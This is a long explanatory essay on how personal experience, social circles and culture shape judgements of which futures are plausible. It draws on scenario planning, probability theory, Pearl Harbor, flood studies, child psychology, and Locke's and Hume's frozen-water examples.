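# How local experience and culture shape judgements of which futures are plausible

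## What it means to call a future plausible

When people hear a description of something that might happen, they usually decide quickly whether to take it seriously or dismiss it as far-fetched. That decision is a judgement of plausibility, and two people can judge the very same words differently. Take the sentence "Next winter this city will be without electricity for three weeks." A woman who grew up with daily power cuts thinks of candles and a neighbour's generator, and wants to know which weeks. A man who has never sat through an outage longer than an afternoon hears the opening of a disaster film. Neither of them has looked at the state of the grid, which is the same for both. (The example is only an illustration; nobody ran it as an experiment.)

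People's judgements of which futures are plausible vary with their local environment: their past experience, the people they deal with, and the culture and institutions they live in. Scholars disagree about whether this dependence is a defect, a sensible use of evidence, or simply what plausibility means. Some of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary.

### Possible, plausible, probable, realistic

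Everyday speech treats these words as near neighbours. They are worth keeping apart:

- A future is possible if neither logic nor what people know of how the world works rules it out.
- It is plausible if someone judges it credible enough to take seriously, usually without attaching a number.
- It is probable to some degree, from 0 to 1, which someone states or implies. (In ordinary speech "probable" means likely. In the numerical sense an event with a 2% chance has a probability too.)
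- A described future is realistic if its details look like things that happen in the actual world.

Anyone would agree that the blackout is possible. The woman finds it plausible and the man does not, but neither has given a probability. How realistic it sounds depends on how someone tells the story.

Writers on the future define these terms differently. Joseph Voros, a futures researcher, sorts futures into a widening cone in The Voroscope's *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017). He counts as plausible whatever could happen on our current understanding of physical laws and social processes, which is close to "possible" in the list above. His "possible" is wider and includes futures that would need knowledge nobody has yet, such as those with warp drive. The Voroscope's earlier post *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) adds a class for futures that people judge preposterous. A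 future can change class as people's knowledge and abilities change, even though the laws of physics stay the same. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* repeats Voros's example of the Apollo 11 Moon landing, an idea that people once placed beyond the preposterous and later came to expect.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann sets a stricter test in *(Im)Plausibility2*, where he arranges the terms as a staircase. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is logically and physically possible, but technically impossible. Something technically possible is feasible only if it also fits the money, law and infrastructure of a particular world. To be plausible, it must be feasible and people must be able to imagine it with some ease, so that "if it actually came about we should not be terribly surprised". Nordmann gives the example of horse-drawn buses, which the past proves feasible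 but nobody would call a plausible form of public transport today. Precedent alone therefore does not make a future plausible. How easily a future can be imagined also depends partly on who is imagining it, so the local environment affects which futures people find plausible.

Nordmann also points out that forecasting a distant future involves two judgements of plausibility. In a world where machines could read minds, it would be plausible for police to arrest people before they commit crimes. Someone who forecasts such arrests is judging both that they would fit that world and that such a world will follow ours. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared, and he doubts that any foresight method can settle disputes about it. He advises restating such claims as claims about trends in the present world, or treating the scenario as an imagined world and dropping the claim that it is coming.

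### Why scenario planners avoid probabilities, and what risk analysts reply

Plausibility became a practical tool in scenario planning, the practice of writing several contrasting accounts of the future and testing plans against each. The oil company Shell was an early user. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's planners sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Around then, the head of planning brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the executives' attention. Wack concentrated on telling plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop. Managers still receive similar advice. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, for example, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues recommend several plausible scenarios instead of one prediction.

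Planners have a good argument for not assigning probabilities to futures. Probabilities over a full set of outcomes must add up to 1, so planners have to list the outcomes first, and any outcome nobody thought of gets no share. They can add a catch-all entry for "something else", but that doesn't help them decide what to prepare for. Probabilities are also based on past frequencies or present knowledge, and either may understate how extreme the future can be. Some questions have no good reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare the new one with. Convergence Analysis, a research group, makes this point about catastrophe from advanced AI, since nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of such systems and how often it has failed.

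Not everyone in the field has chosen plausibility over probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and found that the habit of choosing one or the other had come to define rival schools. They argue that planners should combine the two instead.

*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviewed the existing definitions and concluded that a statement of plausibility mixes how likely an event is with how good the supporting knowledge is. Suppose an engineer who has inspected the grid calls the three-week blackout implausible, and so does a newcomer who cannot think what would cause it. They use the same word, but only the engineer's judgement rests on knowledge of the grid. The paper recommends that analysts state both parts, using imprecise probabilities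 for likelihood and adding a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* presents such probabilities as models of belief for people who cannot honestly name one exact figure. In the simplest case, the analyst gives a range, such as 1% to 10%.

This seems right as far as it goes, and the confusion it is meant to prevent is common. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, found twelve meanings of the word in writing about legal evidence alone. Write P(H|E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E. "H is plausible" can then mean any of the following:

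- P(H|E) > 0, so H is merely not excluded;
- P(H|E) is clearly above 0 but below 0.5;
- P(H|E) is above 0.5 but well short of 1;
- no rival hypothesis under consideration is as probable as H;
- P(E|H) is close to 1, so the evidence is what one would expect if H were true.

The last of these meanings misleads most easily. If a woman has been murdered and her husband's DNA is on her clothes, his guilt is a plausible explanation of the DNA, but so is his innocence, because his DNA would be there anyway. In other meanings on Dahlman's list, a speaker who calls something plausible also warns that the evidence is thin and that more of it could overturn the conclusion. Dahlman holds that probability theory can express all twelve meanings, and disagrees with legal scholars who treat plausibility as something separate. His practical worry is that two people can seem to agree that something is "plausible"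 when one means "not excluded" and the other means "more likely than not".

Some researchers define "plausible" so that it implies nothing about likelihood. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies bearing on whether developers might lose the ability to predict or steer AI systems, and judged the danger "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence points towards the danger, but that this evidence has serious limitations. They state outright that the phrase does not mean the danger is unlikely, but readers who haven't seen the definition will probably assume it does.

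*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of word changes what people think of. Each of 264 graduates recruited online saw a diagram of causes and a current figure, such as the median UK house price of £264,244, and then gave a high and a low value for a later date. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones. For house prices a year ahead, the average gap between high and low was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable" (depending on how complex the diagram was), £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising". Asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values therefore widened the range slightly for house prices, but for COVID-19 deaths in England, the other topic, the difference was too small to tell from chance.

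Derbyshire and his co-authors conclude that people treat the two words much alike, and that the word "plausible" prompts less imagination than scenario planners hope. The death estimates were very scattered and the study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a modest difference. The participants were also lay people working alone for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario exercises can involve several days of group discussion. The researchers' explanation is still persuasive. They cite earlier work in which people in scenario exercises judged a story by looking back at what had happened to them. If plausibility works this way, people will still rely on past experience when the numbers are dropped.

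### Why added detail makes a story less probable

A realistic story and a probable one can come apart in a way that simple arithmetic settles. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the principle the conjunction rule. As Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, state it, the probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability of A alone, because every case in which both happen is already a case in which A happens. In symbols:

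P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The blackout in the earlier example might have a probability of 2%, to use an invented figure. In a more detailed version, an ice storm brings down the main lines and leaves the city without electricity for three weeks. If ice storms account for half of the ways such a blackout could happen, this version has a probability of 1%. A longer version adds that the replacement transformers are stuck in a port because the dockers are on strike. If that would be true in a quarter of the ice-storm cases, the probability falls to 0.25%. Many listeners will still find the longest version easier to believe, because they can see how one event leads to the next and are familiar with storms and strikes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge by how well a description fits their picture of how things happen, and a combination of events can fit that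 picture better than one of those events alone.

There is an honest way for detail to raise an estimate. A listener who could not think of any cause for a long blackout may learn one from the story, and may reasonably decide that blackouts are likelier than he had assumed. But then he must raise his estimate for the bare sentence at least as high as his estimate for the story. The mistake is to rank the story above the sentence. (What imagining a scenario does to people's estimates is a question for experiments, and psychologists have run them.)

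People who write scenarios know this trade-off. *If Anyone Builds It*, a book which argues that advanced AI could end in ruin, includes a detailed story about one AI system. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, explains why. It acknowledges that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and calls the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Here "realistic" means close to how events will really go, which is nearly the reverse of the sense defined above. According to the page, the true future will probably be full of odd details that would be hard to believe in a story, just as a listener in 1925 would have needed a new view of the world before a description of social media or widespread obesity made sense to him.

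The comparison is a good reason not to treat familiarity as a test of truth. But it doesn't support any particular strange prediction, because adding details to a story makes it less probable, whether the details are strange or ordinary.

### The layers of a local environment

Personal experience is the layer closest to the person judging. In the illustration, the woman has lived through a blackout and the man has not. The next layer is the social circle of relatives, colleagues and friends, whose stories substitute for experience and whose reactions show which topics a sensible person may raise. Someone who has never lost power may still take a long blackout seriously if half her street keeps a generator. The third layer is culture and institutions, including schooling, news, religion, professional training and the conduct of government. Where the electricity company publishes a weekly timetable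 of power cuts, even a newcomer treats blackouts as an ordinary part of planning.

The layers can lead to different judgements. A grid engineer who has never lived through a serious outage may still think one plausible because her profession trained her to. Lombardi and colleagues (2016), in *Plausibility judgments in conceptual change and epistemic cognition*, discuss a wider version of this split in topics on which scientists and lay people differ over what is plausible. Treating "experience" as a name for the whole environment is therefore a mistake. A finding about people who lived through a disaster does not automatically apply to people whose friends did, or to people whose government runs drills for one.

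### What the disagreement is about

Arguments on this subject often mix three claims that need separate support. The descriptive claim is that surroundings influence which futures people find plausible. The evaluative claim is that this influence makes their judgements worse. The practical claim is that people who make plans should allow for it.

Hardly anyone denies that local experience and culture shape judgements of plausibility, but that does not show that they make those judgements worse. Living on a flood plain, for example, may well improve a person's judgement about floods. To show that judgements got worse, a critic needs a standard of accuracy. The usual one is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A judgement that a future is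 simply "plausible" includes no probability, so nobody can score it this way, which is one reason claims of bias in this area are harder to prove than they look.

The practical claim can hold even if the evaluative one fails. If every member of a planning team reasons well from what they have seen, but all of them have seen much the same things, their plans will still have gaps where their shared experience does. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, worked from this idea when they asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to draw on their own experience and write short stories about harm from AI in the news. The researchers treated differences in background as a way to identify a wider range of harms, without having to decide whose background was best.

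Three views give different accounts of the dependence on surroundings:

- The error view, which owes its best-known wording to the economist Thomas Schelling, is that people treat lack of familiarity as if it were evidence of low probability, and so underrate low-familiarity risks, dangers of which they have no direct experience and few close precedents.
- The evidence view is that what has happened around a person is real information about what will happen, so that people in different places ought to reach different verdicts.
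- The group view is that people largely settle plausibility together, as Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes in a project where the organisers had to negotiate which futures of nanotechnology would count as plausible.

These views disagree on three questions. The first is how strongly a quiet past counts as evidence about a particular danger. It is strong evidence about burst pipes, but forty quiet years are very weak evidence about an event that happens once in three centuries. The second is whether a group's verdict could be wrong by some standard outside the group, and whether anyone can apply that standard before the event. The third is whether the remedy for a mistaken verdict is better reasoning by one person, more varied evidence, or spending time with different people. For example, an error theorist and an evidence theorist can agree on everything that a man who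 dismisses the blackout has lived through, but disagree about whether forty winters without one gave him good reason to dismiss it.

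## The view that people mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable

Schelling's wording of the error view comes from his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In that book, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined how Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 could take the Americans completely by surprise. The business blog SKMurphy (2018) reproduces long extracts from the foreword.

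Schelling wrote that few governments had ever been more expectant than the American government, but that it had expected the wrong thing. Officials were so busy thinking through the Japanese moves that seemed obvious to them that they neglected to hedge against the one Japan made. He saw this as part of a general habit: "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable."

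### Schelling's circle

Schelling describes the habit of mistaking the unfamiliar for the improbable as a circular chain of claims. The claims differ in kind, and some are easier to defend than others.

A contingency looks strange to planners when they have not seriously considered it. This psychological claim is hard to dispute. An officer who has worked through a raid a dozen times with maps and fuel tables no longer finds it strange, however likely or unlikely he thinks it is. How strange an event seems therefore depends partly on how much time people have spent thinking about it.

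The planners' central mistake is to think the contingency improbable because it looks strange. Japan's readiness to attack Hawaii depended on its ships, fuel and intentions, not on how much time American officers had spent considering the possibility.

Because planners think an unfamiliar danger improbable, they see no need to consider it seriously. This would be a mistake even if they had the probability right, because the attention a danger deserves depends on its probability multiplied by the loss it would bring. A 2% chance of losing a fleet deserves more staff time than an even chance of losing one supply ship. Schelling has some sympathy for the planners. The most important ones are very busy and also responsible for alliance diplomacy and budget hearings, work that seems to require focusing on a few vivid, simple dangers.

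The planners are now back where they started, except that they have a reason for their neglect. Nobody does the work that would show the reason to be a bad one. Someone who underestimates the drive to a new job finds out within a week, whereas a planner who dismisses an unexamined contingency may learn nothing until it happens. (The circle explains how neglect lasts. It doesn't explain how neglect begins, which could be through lack of time, distaste or plain accident.)

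Schelling also concedes that the attack was an improbable choice, and then argues that it was less improbable than it looked. War with the United States was itself a long shot for Japan. Once Japan had decided on war, a strike at the fleet was hardly reckless. In the notation used earlier:

P(war and attack on Hawaii) = P(war) × P(attack on Hawaii given war)

If, for illustration, the chance of war is 20% and the chance of the attack given war is 30%, the chance of both is 6%. As war approaches certainty, that figure rises towards 30%. A planner who judged the attack improbable in a quiet year and did not reassess it would miss the change.

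*Pearl Harbor*, Northridge's article about the errors of American intelligence officers, describes a military intelligence estimate from the time that fits this account well. The estimate considered what would happen if the United States and Japan went to war, so its writers had already granted the first factor. They foresaw huge fleet battles somewhere in the Pacific and even mentioned Japanese cruisers raiding merchant ships in the Gulf of Panama, but they did not mention Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii.

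In Northridge's own account, people dismissed the possibility of the attack because of wishful thinking and because they thought they knew Japan, though their picture of it was false. Americans widely believed that Japanese engineers could only copy, that Japanese factories made nothing durable, and that Japanese pilots saw too poorly to fly or bomb. Foreign observers in China had watched Japanese forces perform well for years, but their reports did not change these beliefs.

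In 1938 Northridge crossed the Pacific with a party of Americans returning from a cheap group tour of Japan. They had all heard of the massacre at Nanking, but the hospitality they had enjoyed had removed any repugnance. They had more first-hand experience of Japan than most of their neighbours, and by his account it made their judgement worse. Here local experience misled people because they trusted a narrow sample too much, a cause that Schelling's chain from the unfamiliar to the improbable leaves out.

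Northridge contrasts them with a professor who had lived in East Asia and seen the Japanese army in action. On 5 December 1941 the professor, who had no access to secret information, warned a public audience to expect a Japanese attack on America, most likely within the next two days. He was nearly sure that the Japanese would also raid Hawaii as a diversion. But one correct forecast, picked out after the event, shows little about what kind of experience produces good forecasts. Wohlstetter warned in a later paper, which SKMurphy also quotes, that once people know the outcome they remember the signals that pointed to it and forget the many irrelevant and contradictory ones. Pearl Harbor illustrates Schelling's chain well, but a single surprise can't establish how often the chain operates.

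### People who have seen the danger, but only at one size

The geographer Robert Kates found a related pattern among people who had plenty of time to learn about the danger they faced. For his 1962 study, he interviewed householders and business owners on the flood plain at LaFollette, Tennessee, where Big Creek had flooded badly in 1950, and compared them with people in five other towns. He called such people prisoners of their experience. According to Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, Kates found that residents could hardly envision a flood much larger than the recent ones.

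They also let their precautions lapse. Several business owners told the interviewers they had stocked sandbags straight after the flood, then gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and were no longer sure where the bags were.

Not everything Kates found counts against the residents. In Aurora, Indiana, and Darlington, Wisconsin, most people were sure that floods would return, and they had prepared for them by raising buildings or moving goods to higher levels. Kates concluded that elaborate precautions of this kind grow out of repeated experience, which looks more like learning than like error. The clear mistake concerns size. Suppose that the river does not change from one generation to the next and that each year's highest water is independent of the last. The highest water in any run of years is then equally likely to fall in any one of them. For someone who remembers m years,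 the chance that the next n years will bring a new record is

n / (m + n)

With thirty years of memory, that is 25% for the coming decade and 50% for the coming thirty years. A resident who treats the worst flood in memory as the worst to prepare for is therefore wrong by a standard that no defender of experience would reject. (The formula does not say by how much the new record will beat the old one.)

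Kates also criticised the experts, complaining that engineers often stated as fact what was really a degree of belief. Engineers use the term "maximum probable flood" for roughly the worst that the local weather and terrain could produce. Yet Kates found that the thousand-year flood in one calculation for Big Creek was about one and a half times the maximum probable flood in another. Travis reads him as saying that the experts denied the uncertainty, much as the residents denied the flood.

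Denial complicates this view. Kates thought that some people ignored outcomes that threatened them. People who avoid thinking about a larger flood will give an interviewer the same answer as people who can't imagine one, but only those who can't imagine it are mistaking the unfamiliar for the improbable.

### Ease of recall

Psychologists usually explain findings like these by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman introduced it in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people heard lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they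 could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

The listeners had heard every name on their list, but they were misled by which names they already knew. Fame is local, so a listener from a country where nobody had heard of these celebrities should have been less prone to the mistake, though the experiment did not test this. Similarly, a person who has lived through three floods can bring a flood to mind at once, which takes more effort for someone who has lived through none.

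The availability heuristic most easily explains why people misjudge things they have some examples of, but Schelling's complaint is about events they have no examples of. The most direct evidence on how people judge such events comes from studies of what young children think can happen.

### Judging what can happen by what has happened

Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible*, asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various events could occur in real life. Children of all ages said that impossible events, such as walking through a brick wall, could not happen and that ordinary ones, such as eating an apple, could. But most of the 4- to 6-year-olds also wrongly said that nobody could keep a zebra as a pet or drink onion juice, which are unusual but possible. The 8-year-olds accepted more of these unusual events, but far fewer than the adults, who accepted them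 about as readily as washing a car. Other researchers have since found the same denials in China and Iran. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), in *Denying the possible*, review the 2007 study and the many that followed it.

When children saw a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that a person could draw the red marble without looking, so low probability was not what led them to judge other events impossible. This may be because they could see every possible outcome in the bag beforehand, whereas nobody had shown them onion juice as a possibility. Shtulman and Carey proposed that a child tries to imagine circumstances in which an event could happen, fails, and takes this failure as evidence that no such circumstances exist. This closely resembles the second step in Schelling's argument, that people think what looks strange is improbable.

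Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *A Similarity Heuristic in Children’s Possibility Judgments*, proposed something simpler. Perhaps children search their memory for a similar event, and say "impossible" if they find none. In three experiments with 250 children aged 5 and 6, they tested whether supplying a similar event would change the answer:

- Children who heard about improbable events went on to judge that similar improbable events could happen.
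- Related events helped more than unrelated ones, so the children were not just becoming more agreeable. A person with a pet elephant, for example, made a pet zebra easier to accept.
- Children still denied impossible events that were related to the known ones. The precedent did not make them credulous.

*Children affirm the possibility of improbable events* reports an experiment with 120 children aged 4 to 6. Hearing an improbable fact, rather than an ordinary one, made the children more likely to accept that a similar improbable event was possible. The facts contained no information about causes that the children could have applied to the new event, so knowing that one odd thing happens was enough to make another seem more possible.

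A child's culture supplies some of these precedents. Goulding and colleagues review a study in which children with a religious upbringing were more likely than secular children to say that a man who parted mountains with a walking stick in a story was real. Many of the religious children knew that Moses had parted the Red Sea. The two groups did not differ when the strange event, such as a tree growing money, resembled nothing in scripture. Upbringing had given the religious children some extra cases to compare with but had not changed their general sense of what can happen.

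### What changes by adulthood

Adults may do something similar. In Goulding and Friedman's *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, adults read about 80 events that ranged from ordinary to impossible. Some rated whether each event was possible, and others rated whether it was similar to something they knew had happened. The events' average ratings on the two questions were strongly correlated. A correlation remained even without the events that people found totally impossible or extremely similar to known ones.

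The researchers call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, because a correlation between averages does not show that people consult similarity first. People might just as well call an event similar to known ones because they have already decided it could happen. An example in the review makes the idea more convincing, though. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but deny that anyone could live to 200. Very few of them know any biology that rules out 200, but they probably do know of people who lived a little past 100, which is much closer to 120 than to 200.

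If adults and children both work from precedents, it is unclear why adults accept the pet zebra. On one account, adults differ from children only in degree. They know more cases, retrieve the relevant ones better, or need less resemblance between the old case and the new one. On another account, children look for a way the event could happen, while adults look for something that would prevent it and accept the event if they find nothing. The second account fits the reasons people give, since young children often just repeat that the thing can't happen, while adults cite a principle or fact that rules it out. Some of the children's difficulty persists in adults, who take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones.

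Goulding and colleagues conclude that no theory yet accounts for all of this. Children deny that people can break rules they have broken themselves, such as not lying to a parent, so they must know both that it happens and how. Some children explain that a person could get a peacock from a pet shop, then deny that anyone could have a pet peacock. A third theory holds that children confuse "can't happen" with "shouldn't happen". There are hints of this in adults too, since those who find more extraordinary actions morally permissible also tend to think more extraordinary achievements possible, including technologies such as teleportation. But if this theory were right, children should deny forbidden acts more firmly than odd ones, and they do the reverse.

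These experiments also don't measure the error Schelling describes, a gap the review does not try to bridge. Participants judged whether something could ever happen, but a planner who dismisses a raid on Hawaii may readily grant that it could happen and still give it far too little weight. The onion juice example also doesn't involve a danger. The studies do support the mechanism his argument depends on, though mostly in people much younger than planners.

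### The absurdity heuristic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, extended the argument from dangers to technology. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that people judge whether a claim is absurd by comparing it with what is typical. The less an event resembles the way things usually go, the less probable they think it is. Eggs that unscramble themselves, water that flows uphill and, he adds, machines that think all seem absurd by this standard.

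Yudkowsky grants that this is often a good way to judge. He credits the economist Robin Hanson with the point that a heuristic is not necessarily a bias. Nearly all objects do not fall upwards, so a rule that they never do is nearly always right, with helium balloons as the exception. Yudkowsky names three situations in which to expect exceptions.

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which an event's strangeness is a poor guide to its probability. In the first, people know the underlying laws. Anyone who can calculate how fast a balloon should rise ought to trust the calculation, even though an object falling upwards seems odd. His historical example is Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. His accusers called it absurd and deliberately misleading to say that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before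 many years. In the second situation, the evidence that should override the impression of strangeness is abstract, such as a statistical result that contradicts common sense. The third matters most for judging futures, and arises when the surface features of a process change over the period in question. Yudkowsky argues that daily life looks so different after fifty years that resemblance to the present is a poor guide.

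Yudkowsky still advises relying on deep regularities, while distrusting superficial ones. Many things in the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but as far as anyone knows, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law, which predates physicists counting mass as a form of energy.

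His boldest claim is that over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" did worse than if they had said "I don't know" and spread their belief evenly over the outcomes, which he calls "maximum entropy". Readers disputed this in the essay's comments. One pointed out that the absurd-sounding things that came true are a self-selected sample, and doubted that the claim would hold for all the predictions people made in 1900.

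A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Take ten yes-or-no predictions that sound absurd, of which one comes true. Score each forecaster by multiplying together the probabilities he gave to what actually happened, so that a higher score is better:

- Giving every prediction 1% scores 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009.
- Giving every prediction 50%, which amounts to "I don't know", scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.
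- Giving every prediction 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039.

If one of the ten predictions comes true, the dismissive forecaster scores about nine times as high as the one who claims to know nothing, but only a quarter as high as the one who gave each prediction a 10% chance. If two come true, the dismissive forecaster scores only about a tenth as high as the one who claims to know nothing. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions have come true, and he gives no count. His weaker claim holds up better. Calling a prediction absurd means giving it a very low probability, and sounding strange is rarely enough evidence for that.

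### Adults accept many things they have never seen

The main objection to the error view comes from the same experiments that support it. Both the children and the adults said they had never heard of pickle-flavoured ice cream or alligators under beds, but the children denied that these things could happen and the adults accepted that they could. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain why people reject an event.

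A defender of the error view can reply that people may find an event plausible without knowing of a similar case if they understand how it could happen. An adult who has never eaten pickle ice cream knows how people make ice cream, and can see that pickles would go in as easily as strawberries. De Forest had never heard a voice from across the Atlantic, but he understood radio. On this amended view, people dismiss an event when they know of no similar case and have no idea how it would come about.

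The evidence for this reply is mixed. In a study that Goulding and colleagues describe, children learned how a juicer works. The explanation did not make them more willing to believe in cauliflower juice when the example was apple juice, but it did when the example was pickle juice. The explanation and the unusual precedent together also worked better than a precedent alone. For children, a mechanism seems to add to a precedent but not replace it. Adults may need less, and the reasons they give suggest that they do.

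Yudkowsky's essay contains another possible reply. He suspects that people react more strongly to absurdity when it would ruin a plan or might be a sign of cheating. For example, they would react more strongly to somebody's claim that a little blue man will catch him when he jumps off a cliff than to his claim that he saw one in the street. If Yudkowsky is right, the ease with which adults accept strange ice cream is weak evidence of how they treat a strange danger that would cost them money to prepare for. He offers no experiment to support this conjecture, but it would explain why a person who accepts odd possibilities in a psychologist's office can dismiss them in a budget meeting.

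The amended view is more believable than the simple one, and less critical of the people it describes. Some doubt looks reasonable when a person knows of no similar case and no way the event could happen, and defenders of relying on experience start from this point. To call the doubt an error, a critic has to show that the person treated the limits of their own knowledge as facts about the world. A natural test would be to ask the person what would stop the event from happening, but people may come up with their reasons after they have reached a verdict. Children can describe how to get a peacock and still deny that it could happen, and adults cite principles, precedents and circumstances to justify what they have already decided.

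## The view that local experience is good evidence

A person can have good reasons to doubt something true. The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, tells of a Dutch ambassador who described Holland to the King of Siam. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water in Holland sometimes became so hard that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the strange things he heard before this because he took the ambassador for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

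The king was wrong about ice, but he had never seen or heard of anything like it, and nothing he knew suggested how a river could turn solid. On this view, he would have been careless to believe the ambassador straight away.

### What counts as evidence

Locke thought that a belief that falls short of certainty could rest on a person's own experience or on other people's testimony about theirs. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked on frozen water during a sharp English winter has both kinds of evidence, because the story fits what he has seen. A listener born in the tropics has only the testimony, so Locke advises him to consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, whether they have an interest in deceiving him, whether their story is consistent and whether anyone contradicts it.

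Locke's defence of local experience covers other people's reports of what they have observed, but not their opinions, which he calls a dangerous thing to rely on. If the opinions of people we think well of were a proper ground for belief, he argues, men would have reason to be "Heathens in Japan, Mahometans in Turkey, Papists in Spain". In the blackout example, the listener gets evidence from a neighbour who remembers three weeks without power, but not from one who merely laughs at the idea.

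This is probably too strict. A grid engineer's opinion sums up many observations that she has no time to list, and a listener who ignored her opinion would lose that evidence. Locke's distinction is still useful, because if ten neighbours all got their opinion from the same newspaper, their agreement should not count as ten separate observations.

### Contrary to experience, or merely unlike it

About sixty years later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume judged the case more carefully in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. His general rule is that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, even if the June week turns out badly. He already knew from experience that the weather varies, so he has no cause to complain that experience misled him.

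Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. According to Hume, the prince "reasoned justly" and naturally needed very strong testimony to accept facts so unlike anything he knew. But Hume adds that frost was only *not conformable* to the prince's experience, rather than *contrary* to it.

An event is contrary to experience if people have observed the same circumstances many times and always seen a different result, and merely not conformable to it if the circumstances are new. Hume gives the example, in a note, of the inhabitants of Sumatra, who have only seen liquid water in their own climate. If their rivers froze, they ought to regard it as a "prodigy". But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what would happen to it there.

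By this standard the prince did better than Locke's king. Both men had reason to doubt the story, but the king said he was sure it was false, even though he had never observed water in a Dutch winter.

Hume also explains why a sensible person from a hot country would not guess that water freezes. Water stays completely liquid as it cools, then hardens suddenly at the freezing point instead of thickening gradually. A ruler who had checked a pond on the coolest nights of the year would have found no hint of what happens a few degrees lower. His observations would have been good evidence against the reasonable guess that water hardens gradually, but no evidence against sudden hardening.

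Hume's contemporaries quickly attacked the argument, mainly because he used it in an essay against belief in miracles. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) traces the dispute from Locke to the philosopher Richard Price. Hume's early critics objected that, on his theory, nobody could infer a new fact. They also argued that he had wrongly reduced trust in testimony to a kind of reasoning from experience, and that miracles were no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's.

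The objection about new facts is serious. If people may believe only what resembles their past, the prince can never learn about ice without travelling. Hume can answer it, because he allows strong testimony to establish an event that nobody alive has seen. His example is total darkness over the earth for eight days from 1 January 1600. If writers in every language agreed that this had happened, and travellers brought back the same tradition from every country, he says philosophers ought to accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

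Hume would not accept that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back to life, however many historians reported it. He treats his example of a worldwide darkness differently because nature seems to decay in other, similar ways, whereas a return from the dead contradicts what people have always observed. His critics could fairly reply that much of the argument then depends on the choice of analogies, and Hume gives no rule for choosing them. But he does allow for new facts and only requires more testimony for them, so the charge that he bars them all is wrong.

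Millican, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the *Enquiry*, reads Hume as denying that anyone perceives a rational connection between past cases and future ones. People expect the future to resemble the past through custom, a kind of instinct. Millican sees no conflict between this and Hume's praise of careful reasoning, because once custom is recognised as the basis of all such reasoning, people can still tell good reasoning from bad by how consistently it follows from that basis. So when Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", he praises the prince's method without guaranteeing that it will work.

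### The ruler's problem in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the ruler should doubt. Let H be the claim that water hardens in colder countries and T the event that a witness says it does. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the ruler gives H a probability of 1% before he hears the story, that a witness would tell it 95% of the time if it were true, and that a witness would tell it 5% of the time if it were false. Then:

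P(H|T) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16%

After hearing the story, the ruler should be sixteen times as confident that water hardens as he was before, but he should still think it more likely false than true. He is right to doubt the story, but he shouldn't be certain that the ambassador is lying, since there is a 16% chance that the ambassador is telling the truth.

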